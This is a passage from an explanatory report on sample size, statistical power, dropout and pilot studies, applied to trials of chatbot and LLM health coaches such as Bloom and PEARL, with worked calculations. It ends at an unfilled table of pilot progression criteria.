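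Detecting a change within one group takes far fewer participants than detecting a difference between groups. According to the Bloom paper, 90 participants are enough to detect a change of 0.3 from baseline, and 54 are enough to detect a change of 0.39. The study could therefore confirm that its participants had become more active, with effects between 0.59 and 0.75, but it had little chance of detecting a modest difference between the two versions of the app.

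### Dropout and non-use

Under subitem 7a-i of JMIR's form, authors describe whether and how their sample size calculation allowed for expected dropout. If Pacer's developers need outcomes from 352 people and expect to lose 20%, they should recruit 352 / 0.8 = 440. Adding 20% to 352 gives 422, which would leave only 338 after the losses. Recruiting more people makes up for lost precision, but not for bias from selective dropout.

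Many researchers do not allow for dropout when they calculate sample size. *A systematic review of randomised controlled trials in rheumatoid arthritis* found that only nine of the 43 trials reporting a sample size calculation had allowed for dropout, and four of those nine had underestimated it. The trials were mostly conventional medical ones, and Eysenbach notes that attrition is far higher in internet trials than in trials with face-to-face contact.

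Non-use increases the required sample size more than dropout does because it dilutes the effect. If only 60% of the Pacer group use it and the others get no benefit, an effect of 0.3 among users becomes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 across the group. The trial then needs 15.7 / 0.18² ≈ 485 people per group, or about 970 in all. With 20% dropout as well, the developers would have to recruit about 1,210.

The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the general checklist, recommends reporting every assumption behind the sample size, including any increase for dropout or non-adherence. One of its examples is a physical activity trial that measured movement with an accelerometer. The researchers planned for a difference of 2.1 units with a standard deviation of 5.3, which makes d about 0.4. They calculated that they needed 202 people, close to the 200 that the formula gives.

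They then allowed for 20% loss to follow-up and 20% non-compliance with the accelerometer or the intervention, which raised the total to 338. Readers can check this total only because the researchers reported these assumptions. It is close to 202 / 0.6, so they seem to have assumed that neither the dropouts nor the non-compliers would provide any data. That is correct for people who don't wear the accelerometer. But if the non-compliant 20% wore it and skipped the intervention, they would dilute the effect, and the trial would need 202 / (0.8 × 0.8²), or about 395 people.

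### How precise Bloom's result is

The range of effects that fit the data matters more than whether a result is significant. With 26 people in one group and 28 in the other, the standard error of a standardised difference is √(1/26 + 1/28), or about 0.27. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the margin is about 0.55. Even if the two groups had finished with the same average, the study could not have ruled out a medium-sized benefit or a medium-sized harm. A trial with 352 people would have a margin of about 0.21.

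Jörke and colleagues estimate that participants using the version with the LLM gained 692 fewer steps a day than those using the version without it. The standard error is 432, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1,540 fewer steps to 155 more.

The paper describes the differences between the groups as small, with d between −0.22 and 0.23. The −0.22 seems to be for steps, since it equals −692 / 432 divided by √54. That conversion suits comparing people with themselves. The usual conversion for two separate groups gives about −0.44, which is not so small. An effect of that size is still well below the smallest detectable effect of 0.78, but the comparison is fair only if both figures are on the same scale.

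It is also unclear what the −692 measures. The paper labels it as the difference in how much the groups' daily steps changed from baseline to the study period, which sounds like an average over the four weeks. But the model in the supplement also includes a weekly trend, and it numbers the baseline as week 0 and the study weeks from 1 to 4. As written, the gap between the groups in week w is:

gap = −692 + 229 × w

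The 229 is the model's estimate of how much the LLM group gained on the control group each week, with a standard error of 137. The formula produces these gaps:

| Week | LLM group's gain minus control group's gain, in steps a day |
|---|---|
| 0 (projected) | −692 |
| 1 | −463 |
| 2 | −234 |
| 3 | −5 |
| 4 | +224 |
| Average of weeks 1 to 4 | About −120 |

On this reading, −692 is the gap projected back to a point before anyone had used the app for a week, and the average gap during the study was about −120 steps. If the researchers instead coded the middle of the study as week zero, −692 is the average gap. The paper's wording fits both readings, because it describes the control group as having higher average activity but also a larger initial increase followed by a steeper decline. The separate gains of 994 and 1,648 steps come from similar models, so they may also be projected starting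 points rather than four-week averages.

Neither reading shows a benefit from the LLM. If −692 is the average, the interval leaves room for a gain of up to 155 steps a day or a loss of up to 1,540. If the average is about −120, a gain of a few hundred steps may also fit the data, but the published tables don't give enough information to calculate the interval. (It depends on how errors in the starting gap and the weekly trend are related.)

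The study does not show that the two versions are equivalent either. Showing equivalence requires a margin chosen beforehand, as in a non-inferiority trial, but applied in both directions.

The rising trend may not be real, because its interval runs from about −40 to +498 steps a week, which includes zero. It is therefore weak evidence that the LLM group had overtaken the control group by the fourth week.

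### Exaggeration in small studies

A small study that does find a significant effect will usually overestimate it. Suppose an LLM coach has a true effect of 0.3, and many teams each test it in a trial the size of Bloom, while others run trials with 352 people:

| If the true effect is 0.3 | 54 people | 352 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a significant result | About 19% | 80% |
| Smallest estimate that would be significant | 0.55 | 0.21 |
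| Average estimate among trials that find a significant benefit | About 0.70 | About 0.34 |

If the true effect is 0.3, only about one in five of the small trials would reach significance, because the estimated effect must be at least 0.55 to be significant in a trial that small. A correct estimate could therefore never be significant. If the true gain is 750 steps a day, the average estimate among the small trials with significant results would be about 1,750.

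This can happen without anyone cheating. All the trials would give the right answer on average, but readers who hear only about the successful ones would think the coach was more than twice as effective as it is. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that this problem adds to others, such as researchers repeating an analysis until it produces a significant result. HealthGuru's 22 minutes of extra sleep may be exaggerated, since it was one of two significant results out of eight in a study of 16 people.

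The published evidence fits this pattern. In the review of 17 phone-based exercise programmes, larger studies found smaller effects. Larger studies may also have given people less support, so this does not prove that the smaller studies overestimated the effects.

von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024), in *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, made a more direct comparison. They found pairs of studies in which researchers had tested a programme in a preliminary study and then tested the same or a refined version in a larger trial. The programmes dealt with smoking, alcohol, violence and sexually transmitted infections. In the 47 pairs with usable data, the researchers looked for features that might make a preliminary study look better, such as having experts deliver the programme. Where the preliminary study had such a feature and the larger trial did not, the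 effect fell by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. Where neither study had any of these features, it still fell by 0.24, and the larger trials found only a third to a half of the original effect.

Part of that second fall is probably due to selection. Researchers are more likely to run a large trial after an encouraging small one, and some small studies get encouraging results by luck. The programmes may also have changed in ways that von Klinggraeff and colleagues did not record. The first finding is also a reason for caution about LLM coaches, because a researcher spent an hour helping each of Bloom's participants get started, and a trial with 1,000 people could hardly do the same.

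### Why a pilot's effect is a poor guide

Researchers often plan a large trial by running a pilot and putting its effect size into the sample-size formula. Pacer's developers might run a 54-person pilot, find a significant effect of 0.7, and calculate that they need only 64 people for the main trial. If the true effect is 0.3, that trial would have little more than a 20% chance of a significant result. If it failed, the developers would probably conclude that Pacer had stopped working, when the pilot had overestimated its effect.

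Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, raises a more basic objection. Researchers need to plan a trial around an effect large enough to matter, and a pilot gives only some idea of the effect they might find. Deciding what matters means judging what would be useful to patients or make doctors change their advice. In the accelerometer trial, for example, the researchers chose 2.1 units because it equalled about 30 minutes of fairly slow walking a day. Pacer's developers could ask a health service how many extra steps would justify the subscription, then choose a sample large enough to detect that gain.

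Sim also argues against using a pilot's estimated effect to decide whether to run a full trial. Sim cites simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which researchers ran a full trial whenever the pilot's estimate exceeded 0.25. They ran one 19% of the time when the treatment had no effect, and gave up 19% of the time when the true effect was 0.5.

Some researchers proceed to a full trial if the pilot's confidence interval includes the smallest worthwhile effect, but a smaller pilot has a wider interval and so passes more easily. In one pilot of splints with 12 stroke survivors, the researchers recommended a full trial because their intervals included a 40% improvement, although most of the intervals also included a wide range of much smaller effects.

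One argument for using a pilot's effect estimate is that ignoring the only data available would be wasteful. Sim accepts that researchers may look at the estimate for informal reassurance, or combine it with solid evidence from elsewhere. This seems right, as long as the estimate doesn't set the sample size. *A tutorial on pilot studies* warns that estimates from small samples may be unrealistic or biased.

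A pilot can still provide an estimate of the standard deviation, since how much people's steps vary is an empirical question, but the estimate is rough. A common rule of thumb is 12 people per group. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that this number is based on how precisely a pilot of that size can estimate the variance. With 24 people, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 23% below the estimate to 42% above it. Since the number of people needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, the main trial might need twice as many as the pilot suggests. Sim recommends increasing the pilot's estimate to be safe and notes that researchers can often revise the sample size as data from the main trial come in.

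### Power after the results are in

When a small study finds no significant effect, researchers sometimes calculate its power from the effect they observed. This adds no information, because observed power is calculated from the same effect and standard error as the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, because if the true effect equalled the observed one, about half of repeated studies would produce estimates below the significance threshold.

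Bloom's step result, for example, has a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction for multiple tests, which corresponds to an observed power of about 36%. Observed power can be calculated directly from the p-value, and it is low after almost any non-significant result, so it can't distinguish a useless coach from a study that was too small. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says there is "no value" in calculating power from a trial's own results, and warns that it may mislead readers. *Sample size*, a 1995 article, had already described power calculations as vital for designing a study but arguably useless for interpreting its result.

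The smallest detectable effect is different because it does not depend on the effect observed. Bloom's 0.78 follows from the number of participants, so the researchers could have calculated it before anyone enrolled. With so few participants, the study was unlikely to detect a modest benefit.

In steps, the figure is 2.80 times the standard error, or 2.80 × 432 ≈ 1,210 a day for the difference that the researchers tested. For the study to have a good chance of detecting an effect, the LLM would have had to add about 1,200 steps a day beyond the control group's gain. Jörke and colleagues' calculation is therefore useful, although they also cite the small effects they observed as a sign of low power, which the sample size alone is enough to establish.

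Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more informative still, because it shows which effects remain plausible.

### What repeated measurements can save

The formula assumes one measurement per person, but a watch records steps every day. *Targeting Next Generations to Change the Common Practice of Underpowered Research* argues that measuring participants intensively over time can give a study enough power even when there are few of them. Jörke and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits because their model used daily data.

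Averaging each person's steps over several days can reduce the number of participants a study needs, by an amount that depends on two correlations. The first, r, is the correlation between the same person's step counts on different days. Averaging over m days multiplies the variance by (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m. With a correlation of 0.5, seven days reduce the variance to 57% of the single-day variance, and 28 days reduce it to 52%. More days can't reduce it below 50%, because they average out a person's day-to-day variation but not the lasting differences between people.

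Adjusting for baseline data can remove much of the variation caused by those lasting differences. If people's baseline and later steps have a correlation of R, the adjustment multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − R². With R = 0.7, that is 0.51, so the trial needs about half as many people.

The next table applies both savings to a trial of Pacer with a true gain of 750 steps a day. It assumes that steps on a single day have a standard deviation of 3,500, which makes the standard deviation of a 28-day average about 2,500, as in the first example:

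| Data the researchers use | People needed in both groups |
|---|---|
| Steps on one day at the end | About 680 |
| Average over seven days | About 390 |
| Average over 28 days | About 350 |
| Average over 28 days, adjusted for baseline (R = 0.7) | About 180 |

Collecting 28 days of data and a good baseline therefore cuts the number of participants needed by nearly three-quarters compared with measuring a single day. But 180 is still more than three times Bloom's 54. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with 54 people would require a correlation with the baseline of about 0.92. That is unlikely in a study where people are trying to change their habits, because some will change much more than others.

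Researchers can also easily double-count the smaller sample that daily data allow. If they take the effect size d from earlier trials that averaged steps over several weeks, it already includes most of the benefit of daily data, and only the baseline adjustment is left to reduce the sample further.

*Motivational Enhancement Interventions to Increase Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Use in Sexual Minority Men*, the protocol for a 70-person pilot trial of HIV prevention, puts the smallest detectable effect at 0.53 if the correlation between a person's repeated measurements is 0.10, and at 0.79 if it is 0.80. The detectable effect is larger at the higher correlation because each new measurement adds little information.

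Adjusting for baseline steps may reduce the sample size less in longer trials, since people's steps this month probably predict their steps next month better than their steps next year. If R falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the reduction falls from 49% to 25%. Dropout and non-use also increase the number of people needed. If 60% of people use Pacer and 20% drop out, the trial in the last row of the table needs about 625 people instead of 180.

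## What larger trials and reviews of chatbots have found

The largest trials of digital coaching had hundreds or thousands of participants. They tested either rule-based chatbots or apps in which software chooses which ready-made message to send, not LLM coaches. Randomised trials of LLM coaches are smaller, and few measured behaviour.

### Reviews of chatbots

The best-known average, a gain of 735 steps a day, comes from a 2023 meta-analysis by Singh and colleagues, as reported in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The meta-analysis covered 19 trials of chatbots for exercise, diet and sleep, each with between 25 and 958 participants. Standardised effects on activity, diet and sleep ranged from 0.28 to 0.59, according to *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*.

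These trials took place before LLM coaches existed. According to its abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, the review also accepted non-randomised studies and studies that only compared people before and after. Some of the gain of 735 daily steps may therefore be due to the season or to people's motivation when they signed up. If daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,500, the gain is about 0.3 standard deviations, almost the same as the average for phone-based exercise programmes in general. The review is reasonable evidence that a programme with a chatbot can help people walk more, but not that the conversation causes the increase.

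By October 2024, there had been only about a dozen randomised trials of chatbots for exercise, with fewer than 2,500 participants in total.

*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 studies of AI chatbots published before March 2024, 14 of them randomised trials. In ten of the 43 studies, people used the chatbot only once. More than half of the chatbots ran on ready-made platforms such as Google Dialogflow and IBM Watson, so most of this evidence isn't about LLMs either.

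Thirty-three of the studies reported changes in health behaviour, across 120 comparisons. Ninety-eight comparisons were positive, and 43 showed at least a moderate effect (above 0.5). Fu and colleagues fairly call this evidence "exploratory but promising", but the 98 positive results are weaker evidence than they first appear.

### Why counting positive results is weak evidence

A comparison counts as positive even if the difference is tiny. If a chatbot does nothing, about half of all comparisons will favour it by chance. The next table shows what to expect from many randomised comparisons, each with 54 people:

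| True effect (d) | Positive comparisons | Comparisons above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 50% |
| Fu and colleagues' count | 82% | 36% |

A true effect of just 0.25 would produce the share of positive results that Fu and colleagues found, but they found a higher share of larger effects than it would predict. Some of the chatbots may have worked well, but very small studies would also produce more large estimates, and a count can't distinguish between these explanations.

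The 120 comparisons are also not independent, because they come from 33 studies, an average of between three and four each, and results from the same people tend to be correlated. A study with 20 people counts as much as one with 1,000. Without a control group, a seasonal change such as lighter evenings can produce a positive result by itself.

Reviews limited to LLMs have fewer studies to draw on. Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, covered 13 studies and found good results for engagement, but limited evidence of a direct and lasting effect on objectively measured activity. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* describes the evidence for chatbots as substantially weaker than that for structured digital treatment programmes. One of its examples is Paola, a virtual coach built on IBM Watson, which 31 adults used for 12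 weeks. Of these participants, 90% stayed to the end of the study, but about a quarter did not complete their first weekly check-in on their own.

### PEARL: 13,463 Fitbit users

The largest individual trial is Google's PEARL, described in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026). Google owns Fitbit and employs most of the authors. The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. Three groups received a short daily message encouraging them to be active, and the fourth received no messages.

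PEARL sent participants messages from a library of about 155. Behavioural scientists wrote most of them, and LLMs drafted some, which experts then checked. Participants could not hold a conversation with the system, so PEARL did not test an LLM coach.

The three message groups differed only in how the software chose the day's message. In the first, it chose at random. In the second, it followed a fixed rule based on a survey about what kept each person from exercising. In the third, it used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its earlier choices. Every day, the bandit picked one of six themes and sent the message in the morning or the afternoon. It then compared the person's steps over the next 24 hours with their usual level, and gradually favoured the choices that had worked for similar people. It also made some choices at random to keep learning.

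| Group | Daily steps before the study | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change by month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 | +289 |
| Random messages | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 | +353 |
| Fixed rule | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 | +354 |
| Bandit | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 | +490 |

More than half of the bandit group's gain also appeared in the group without messages. The researchers used regression to estimate the remaining difference at 210 steps a day (95% interval roughly 46 to 374), or about a tenth of a standard deviation. This claim is on the fifth rung of the ladder and is based on far more data than any small study could offer.

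The abstract presents this result as part of the prespecified primary analysis, but it isn't among the four primary comparisons listed in the methods section. Those compared random messages with no messages, the fixed rule with random messages, and the bandit with each of the other two message groups. None of the four was statistically significant at two months. The researchers registered the trial retrospectively, so readers can't use the registry to check what they had planned.

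The bandit may still have been better than random messages, which it beat by 147 steps with a standard error of 83. That standard error is almost exactly what you get by treating each person's baseline and second-month steps as if they came from two different people, which loses much of the precision gained from having a baseline. If the correlation between the two were 0.5, a paired analysis would give a standard error of about 60, and the 147-step difference would probably be statistically significant. The fixed rule beat random messages by only 12 steps, so tailoring messages to a survey of people's obstacles seems to have added very little.

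Missing data are a bigger concern. The main analysis included 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised (the paper gives 68%). Some exclusions are harmless, such as those of people who turned out to have walked too much before the study, because the messages could not have affected that. But 1,522 people withdrew, most often from the group without messages, and another 1,511 had too few days of data. The analysis kept 55% of the group without messages and 59% of the bandit group. Because the effect is so small, even modest differences between the groups in who left could affect the result.

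The report follows CONSORT-EHEALTH and reports these losses openly, including withdrawals and exclusions. It states that the main analysis is not a true intention-to-treat analysis and includes a check with multiple imputation. As a measure of use, it reports that 5,514 people rated nearly 93,000 messages.

As in the Bloom study, even the control group gave some favourable ratings. In the exit survey, 11% of the control group, which received no messages, rated the messages' customisation and relevance favourably, compared with 37% of the bandit group. Nearly half of the control group members who answered said they would recommend the messages to friends or family.

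### An app against human coaches

A trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2025, reached the sixth rung, on health. Over a year, it compared two ways of delivering the Diabetes Prevention Program, an established American lifestyle programme, to 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight at clinics in Maryland and Pennsylvania. Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *An App and Human Coaches Went Head to Head on Diabetes Prevention* (2026) reports that one group had human coaches and the other had a fully automated app and a smart scale.

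*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review that includes the trial, classifies the app as "conversational/adaptive AI". The app was adaptive, but it was not an LLM coach. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* explains that it worked through daily personalised push notifications. The trial is therefore not evidence that chatbots can match human coaches.

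Participants met the primary outcome if they lost at least 5% of their weight while keeping their blood sugar below the diabetic range, lost at least 4% and were active enough, or lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by at least 0.2 points.

| Result at 12 months | App | Human coach |
|---|---|---|
| Met the primary outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
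| Median activity per week | 210.5 minutes | 174.4 minutes |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

The app met the trial's test for non-inferiority. The one-sided 95% bound allows for a success rate up to 8.2 percentage points lower than the human coaches', a gap equal to about a quarter of their rate. This is good evidence that the app was not much worse, but it doesn't establish that the two were equal.

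Everyone in the trial was assigned to a programme, so the claim that the app improves health depends on earlier evidence that human coaching works. Human coaching may have been less effective in this trial, because 17% of the people assigned to it never started and only half completed it. But a health service would face the same problem, and an app that more people start has an advantage.

CONSORT-EHEALTH recommends reporting how many people started and completed each programme, which makes the main result much easier to interpret. Comparing the completion rates requires some care, because keeping up with an app is a different task from attending 16 weekly sessions followed by less frequent ones.

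### Randomised trials with LLMs

One of the larger LLM trials was a six-month study of 280 people who exercised alone, with a human partner or with an LLM-driven partner. Participants felt a stronger sense of presence with human partners but found the LLM's encouragement steadier. These results are on the second rung because they concern what people thought of their partner. The trial also tested an exercise partner, which has a different role from a coach.

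Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, combined an LLM with a bandit. Over 28 days, participants answered a short daily survey about matters such as their confidence and then received a message encouraging them to walk. Chance decided each day which of five methods would produce the message, a design called micro-randomisation. People rated each message from 1 to 5:

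| Who chose the type of message | Who wrote it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Researchers, in advance | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Researchers, in advance | 2.76 |
| LLM | LLM | 3.79 |
| LLM with the last ten days' history | LLM | 3.89 |
| Bandit | LLM | 3.79 |

People preferred the LLM's messages. After adjustment, messages with fixed wording and a random type scored 0.93 points lower than those from the LLM alone, with an interval of about 0.68 to 1.18. The estimate was this precise with only 54 active participants because the effect was large and people rated messages produced by different methods. Song and colleagues point out that the LLM's messages were longer, which may have made them seem more personal. Longer standard messages would have made the comparison fairer.

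This is strong evidence for a claim on the second rung, but the study did not measure steps. It could have compared people's steps in the 24 hours after each kind of message, as PEARL did, but even that would have shown only short-term effects. Everyone received a mixture of all five kinds, so the study could not have measured the effect of a month of LLM messages.

The study clearly reported its dropout and missing data. Ninety-three people enrolled, and 54 took part actively. Those 54 gave 941 ratings, covering 62% of the days on which they could have rated a message, or 36% if all 93 are counted. Only 28 people had matching motivation surveys from before and after. Their agreement that "exercise is a waste of time" rose by 0.46 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the final survey fell in exam season, so the rise is no reason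 to think that the messages put people off exercise.

Li and colleagues tested how the amount of empathy an LLM coach expresses affects its users. Thirteen people used three versions of a WhatsApp coach, all built on GPT-4o, over six weeks. They struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful, but the more empathetic versions were associated with larger average increases in steps. Li and colleagues conclude that empathy influenced behaviour, which is too strong a claim for a study of 13 people who reported their own steps. If a larger trial confirmed the pattern, it would show that people can prefer a coach that helps them less.

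They also report that the fewest people dropped out when the empathetic version came first. If the groups were equal, only four or five people would have started with each version, so one person leaving could change the ranking.

In a 2025 pilot trial with 36 participants, Oh and colleagues tested a chatbot designed to build a relationship with its users. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* reports that "constant engagement" with the chatbot led to more activity than in the control group. If this compares only committed users with the whole control group, it has the same flaw as comparing Pacer's users with everyone who got a step counter. Even a proper comparison would have had 80% power only for effects of about 0.9 or more, so the trial is better evidence about whether people will use such a chatbot than about whether it makes them more active.

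### Lessons from mental health

Therapy chatbots have a different purpose from health coaches, but trials of them also show how results depend on the comparator. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot that generates its replies. That figure is the change within one group, so it doesn't measure the chatbot's effect. The trial's control group was a waiting list, which is a weak comparator.

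In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI. The study had no control group. Depression and anxiety fell by 0.93 and 0.79 standard deviations in ten weeks, but everyone had at least moderate symptoms at the start, so some improvement was likely even without the chatbot. The paper concludes that such a chatbot is feasible, and the study's design cannot support a stronger conclusion.

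Some controlled trials have been less encouraging. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes a 30-day pilot of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills. Forty-two of 45 people completed the pilot, and changes in mindfulness and emotional regulation did not differ significantly between its three groups. With about 14 people per group, the pilot was probably too small to detect effects below about one standard deviation.

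Other results favour chatbots. In a 12-week trial, distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform ended with lower anxiety than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The trial also had a third group on a waiting list, which the diabetes trial lacked, so it could test whether the therapy itself worked.

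*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a moderate pooled reduction in depression (0.40 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.62) but almost none in anxiety (0.03, with an interval from a reduction of 0.15 to an increase of 0.09). If chatbots can help with depression but not with anxiety, their success in therapy is a poor basis for predicting how much people will walk with a chatbot coach.

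### Where large and small studies agree

Studies of all sizes have found that people like personalised messages and that control groups often improve. Bloom's control group became more active, and so did the people in PEARL who received no messages.

The estimated benefit in the older chatbot trials is 735 extra steps a day, more than three times PEARL's 210. Both estimates may be right, because a chatbot that helps someone plan their week is a stronger intervention than one short message a day. But the gap could also come from study design, since PEARL had a randomised control group that could already see its own step counts, and Singh and colleagues included some studies with no control group.

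Anyone planning a trial of an LLM coach should take the smaller figure seriously, particularly if the control group will also have a good app. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require about 3,100 people, compared with 350 for an effect of 0.3.

Small trials can give convincing results when the effect is very large. In a trial by Nayak and colleagues, included in the review of AI in healthcare, 32 adults with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin dose either with a conversational AI system or in the standard way with a clinician. Blood sugar came under control in 81% of the AI group and 25% of the standard care group. The confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 28 to 85 percentage points, but even the lower end would matter to patients. Changing an insulin dose affects blood sugar directly, while an exercise coach first has to persuade people to exercise. The exercise trials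 give no reason to expect an effect nearly as large.

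## What small studies are for, and the steps from probe to trial

If an LLM coach adds as few daily steps as PEARL's messages did, a trial would need thousands of people to detect the effect. Teams with a new coach rarely have access to that many, and the coach's first version usually has faults they should fix before a large trial. Small studies can find those faults, and a few designs can test whether the coach causes a change in behaviour, even with a small number of people.

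### The case for leaving behaviour until later

Klasnja, Consolvo and Pratt (2011) argue in *How to evaluate technologies for health behavior change in HCI research* that researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) should not have to prove that a new system changed behaviour. They call such proof "often infeasible as well as unnecessary" for a useful contribution, especially early in a system's design. They recommend testing the system's particular strategy, such as getting people to monitor themselves, to see whether it works, and studying people's experiences in depth.

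One reason to start with small studies is that lasting change takes months to appear, and a trial that long would tie a team to a prototype it already wants to replace. A team also learns little from a trial alone about why a coach did or didn't work. If Pacer, the invented coach, had no effect, the step counts would not show whether people ignored its reminders, disliked its plans, or made good plans and then stayed in because of the rain.

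Bloom's garden shows how a small study can test a strategy. A garden on a lock screen can motivate people only if they notice it growing. Before the main study, Jörke and colleagues showed 100 people online a picture of the garden for five seconds and then a second picture for two. They asked whether the garden had moved forward, moved backward or stayed the same. People were right 96% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The test needed no exercise data, and it ruled out one way the garden could fail.

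*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes a similar test of Aimi, an LLM coach. Eighteen adults each chatted with Aimi, a newly trained human coach and a rule-based chatbot. An expert counted how often each coach reflected back what the person had said, a core skill in motivational interviewing. The median was 0.84 reflections per question for Aimi, 0.62 for the human and 0.25 for the rule-based chatbot.

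This is useful evidence that Aimi follows its method, although only one expert coded the transcripts. Aimi also drew out the most talk about wanting to change, but the study is less informative about clients because the participants were pretending to be inactive, and 12 of the 18 already met the activity guidelines.

Jörke and colleagues cite Klasnja, Consolvo and Pratt to explain why their study of Bloom was not a clinical test of behaviour change. Some of their findings are the kind that Klasnja, Consolvo and Pratt defend. For example, step counts could not have shown that many people began giving one-word replies as Beebo's questions became repetitive, which left Beebo with less information for personalising its help.

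### Objections

Researchers can use this argument to justify not measuring behaviour change only if they don't then claim it, and even so, readers may infer it. In Bloom's abstract, Jörke and colleagues report no advantage for the LLM in short-term activity, but they also suggest that LLMs may be better at changing the attitudes that come before lasting changes in behaviour. Stanford then told the public that an AI health coach could change their mindset. Although researchers can't control headlines, they can state in the abstract which effects their study was too small to detect.

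Another danger is that a field keeps producing prototypes and never tests them, which can happen if every paper presents a new system. *Mind the Theoretical Gap* (2013) counted 136 papers that mentioned behaviour change in ten years of proceedings from CHI, the main HCI conference, and 76% of them were from the last four of those years.

Kwon, Hur and Yi (2013), who analysed 86 papers on web-based diet programmes, believed that health researchers do not use or evaluate the technologies that HCI researchers develop. Jörke and colleagues make the related complaint that most earlier work on LLM coaches assumes LLMs are effective without comparing them with older approaches. Neither paper counts how many prototypes later reached a proper trial, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

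Design studies can also be wrong. Murray, Hekler and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evaluating Digital Health Interventions* that randomised trials have repeatedly overturned assumptions from observational and non-randomised research. Participants may believe that a chatbot's kind tone made them walk more when the weather had a larger effect.

Murray and colleagues offer a sensible way to decide when small studies are no longer enough. They recommend a randomised trial once the product and its support are stable, people can deliver both as intended, and there is a reasonable chance of a worthwhile benefit. Bloom was not stable in 2025. Beebo was still making errors with plans and the developers were still fixing bugs, so a trial with hundreds of people would have been premature. Jörke and colleagues now call for one lasting several months to a year, and list improvements to make to Beebo.

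### Development in stages

The ORBIT model sets out a path from an idea to a trial. Czajkowski, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *From Ideas to Efficacy*, present it as a framework for developing behavioural treatments for chronic disease. Like drug development, it has four phases, which might look like this for Pacer:

1. **Design.** The developers decide whom Pacer is for and how many extra steps would matter to their health. Then they refine its prompts, reminders and check-ins.
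2. **Preliminary testing.** They give a fixed version to a small group to see whether it looks promising and whether a trial is practical.
3. **Efficacy.** They run a randomised trial under good conditions.
4. **Effectiveness.** They test Pacer in ordinary clinics, without researchers on hand to help.

The team sets a milestone before each phase and returns to an earlier phase if it misses that milestone. *Guidance on selecting a translational framework for intervention development* (Guastaferro and Pfammatter, 2023) gives the example of an average weight loss of 5% in most participants.

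For Pacer, the milestone might be a gain of 1,000 steps a day in most of the 20 users. Reaching it would not show that Pacer works, because people often walk more in spring anyway. Missing it would be more informative, because if keen volunteers with researchers checking on them don't walk more even in spring, a large trial is probably not worth running.

GPTCoach and Bloom belong mostly to the design phase, although Bloom's study was randomised. So does *Applying the ORBIT model to design a patient-facing mHealth app*, a study of what patients need from an app for preventing diabetes.

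ORBIT doesn't specify a study design for each phase. Guastaferro and Pfammatter also find it unclear how to apply ORBIT to products with several components, and note that it offers little direction if circumstances change, other than returning to an earlier phase. The last two gaps are serious for a coach that combines chat, plans and notifications and depends on a model that its provider may withdraw.

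### Pilot trials and progression criteria

A pilot trial carries out all or part of a future trial on a smaller scale. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) extended the general checklist to pilots. Their 26 items apply to any randomised study that fits this definition, whatever it is called. One new item covers progression criteria, which are the results that would lead researchers to go ahead with the main trial, change it or abandon it. Researchers using the checklist report the criteria they set in advance and any changes they propose for the main trial.

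*Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* suggests that a traffic-light system may be better than a simple stop-or-go choice. Green means go, amber means make changes and red means stop. It also recommends setting recruitment targets as a rate per centre, which is easy to scale up.

Suppose Pacer's developers plan a main trial with about 1,210 people, the number they need if the effect on users is 0.3 standard deviations, 60% of the Pacer group use it and 80% of participants provide final data. They hope to enrol everyone in a year at ten clinics, or about ten people per clinic per month. They first run a pilot with 60 people at one clinic, and take the green thresholds from those assumptions:

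| Measure | Red | Amber | Green | Pilot result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
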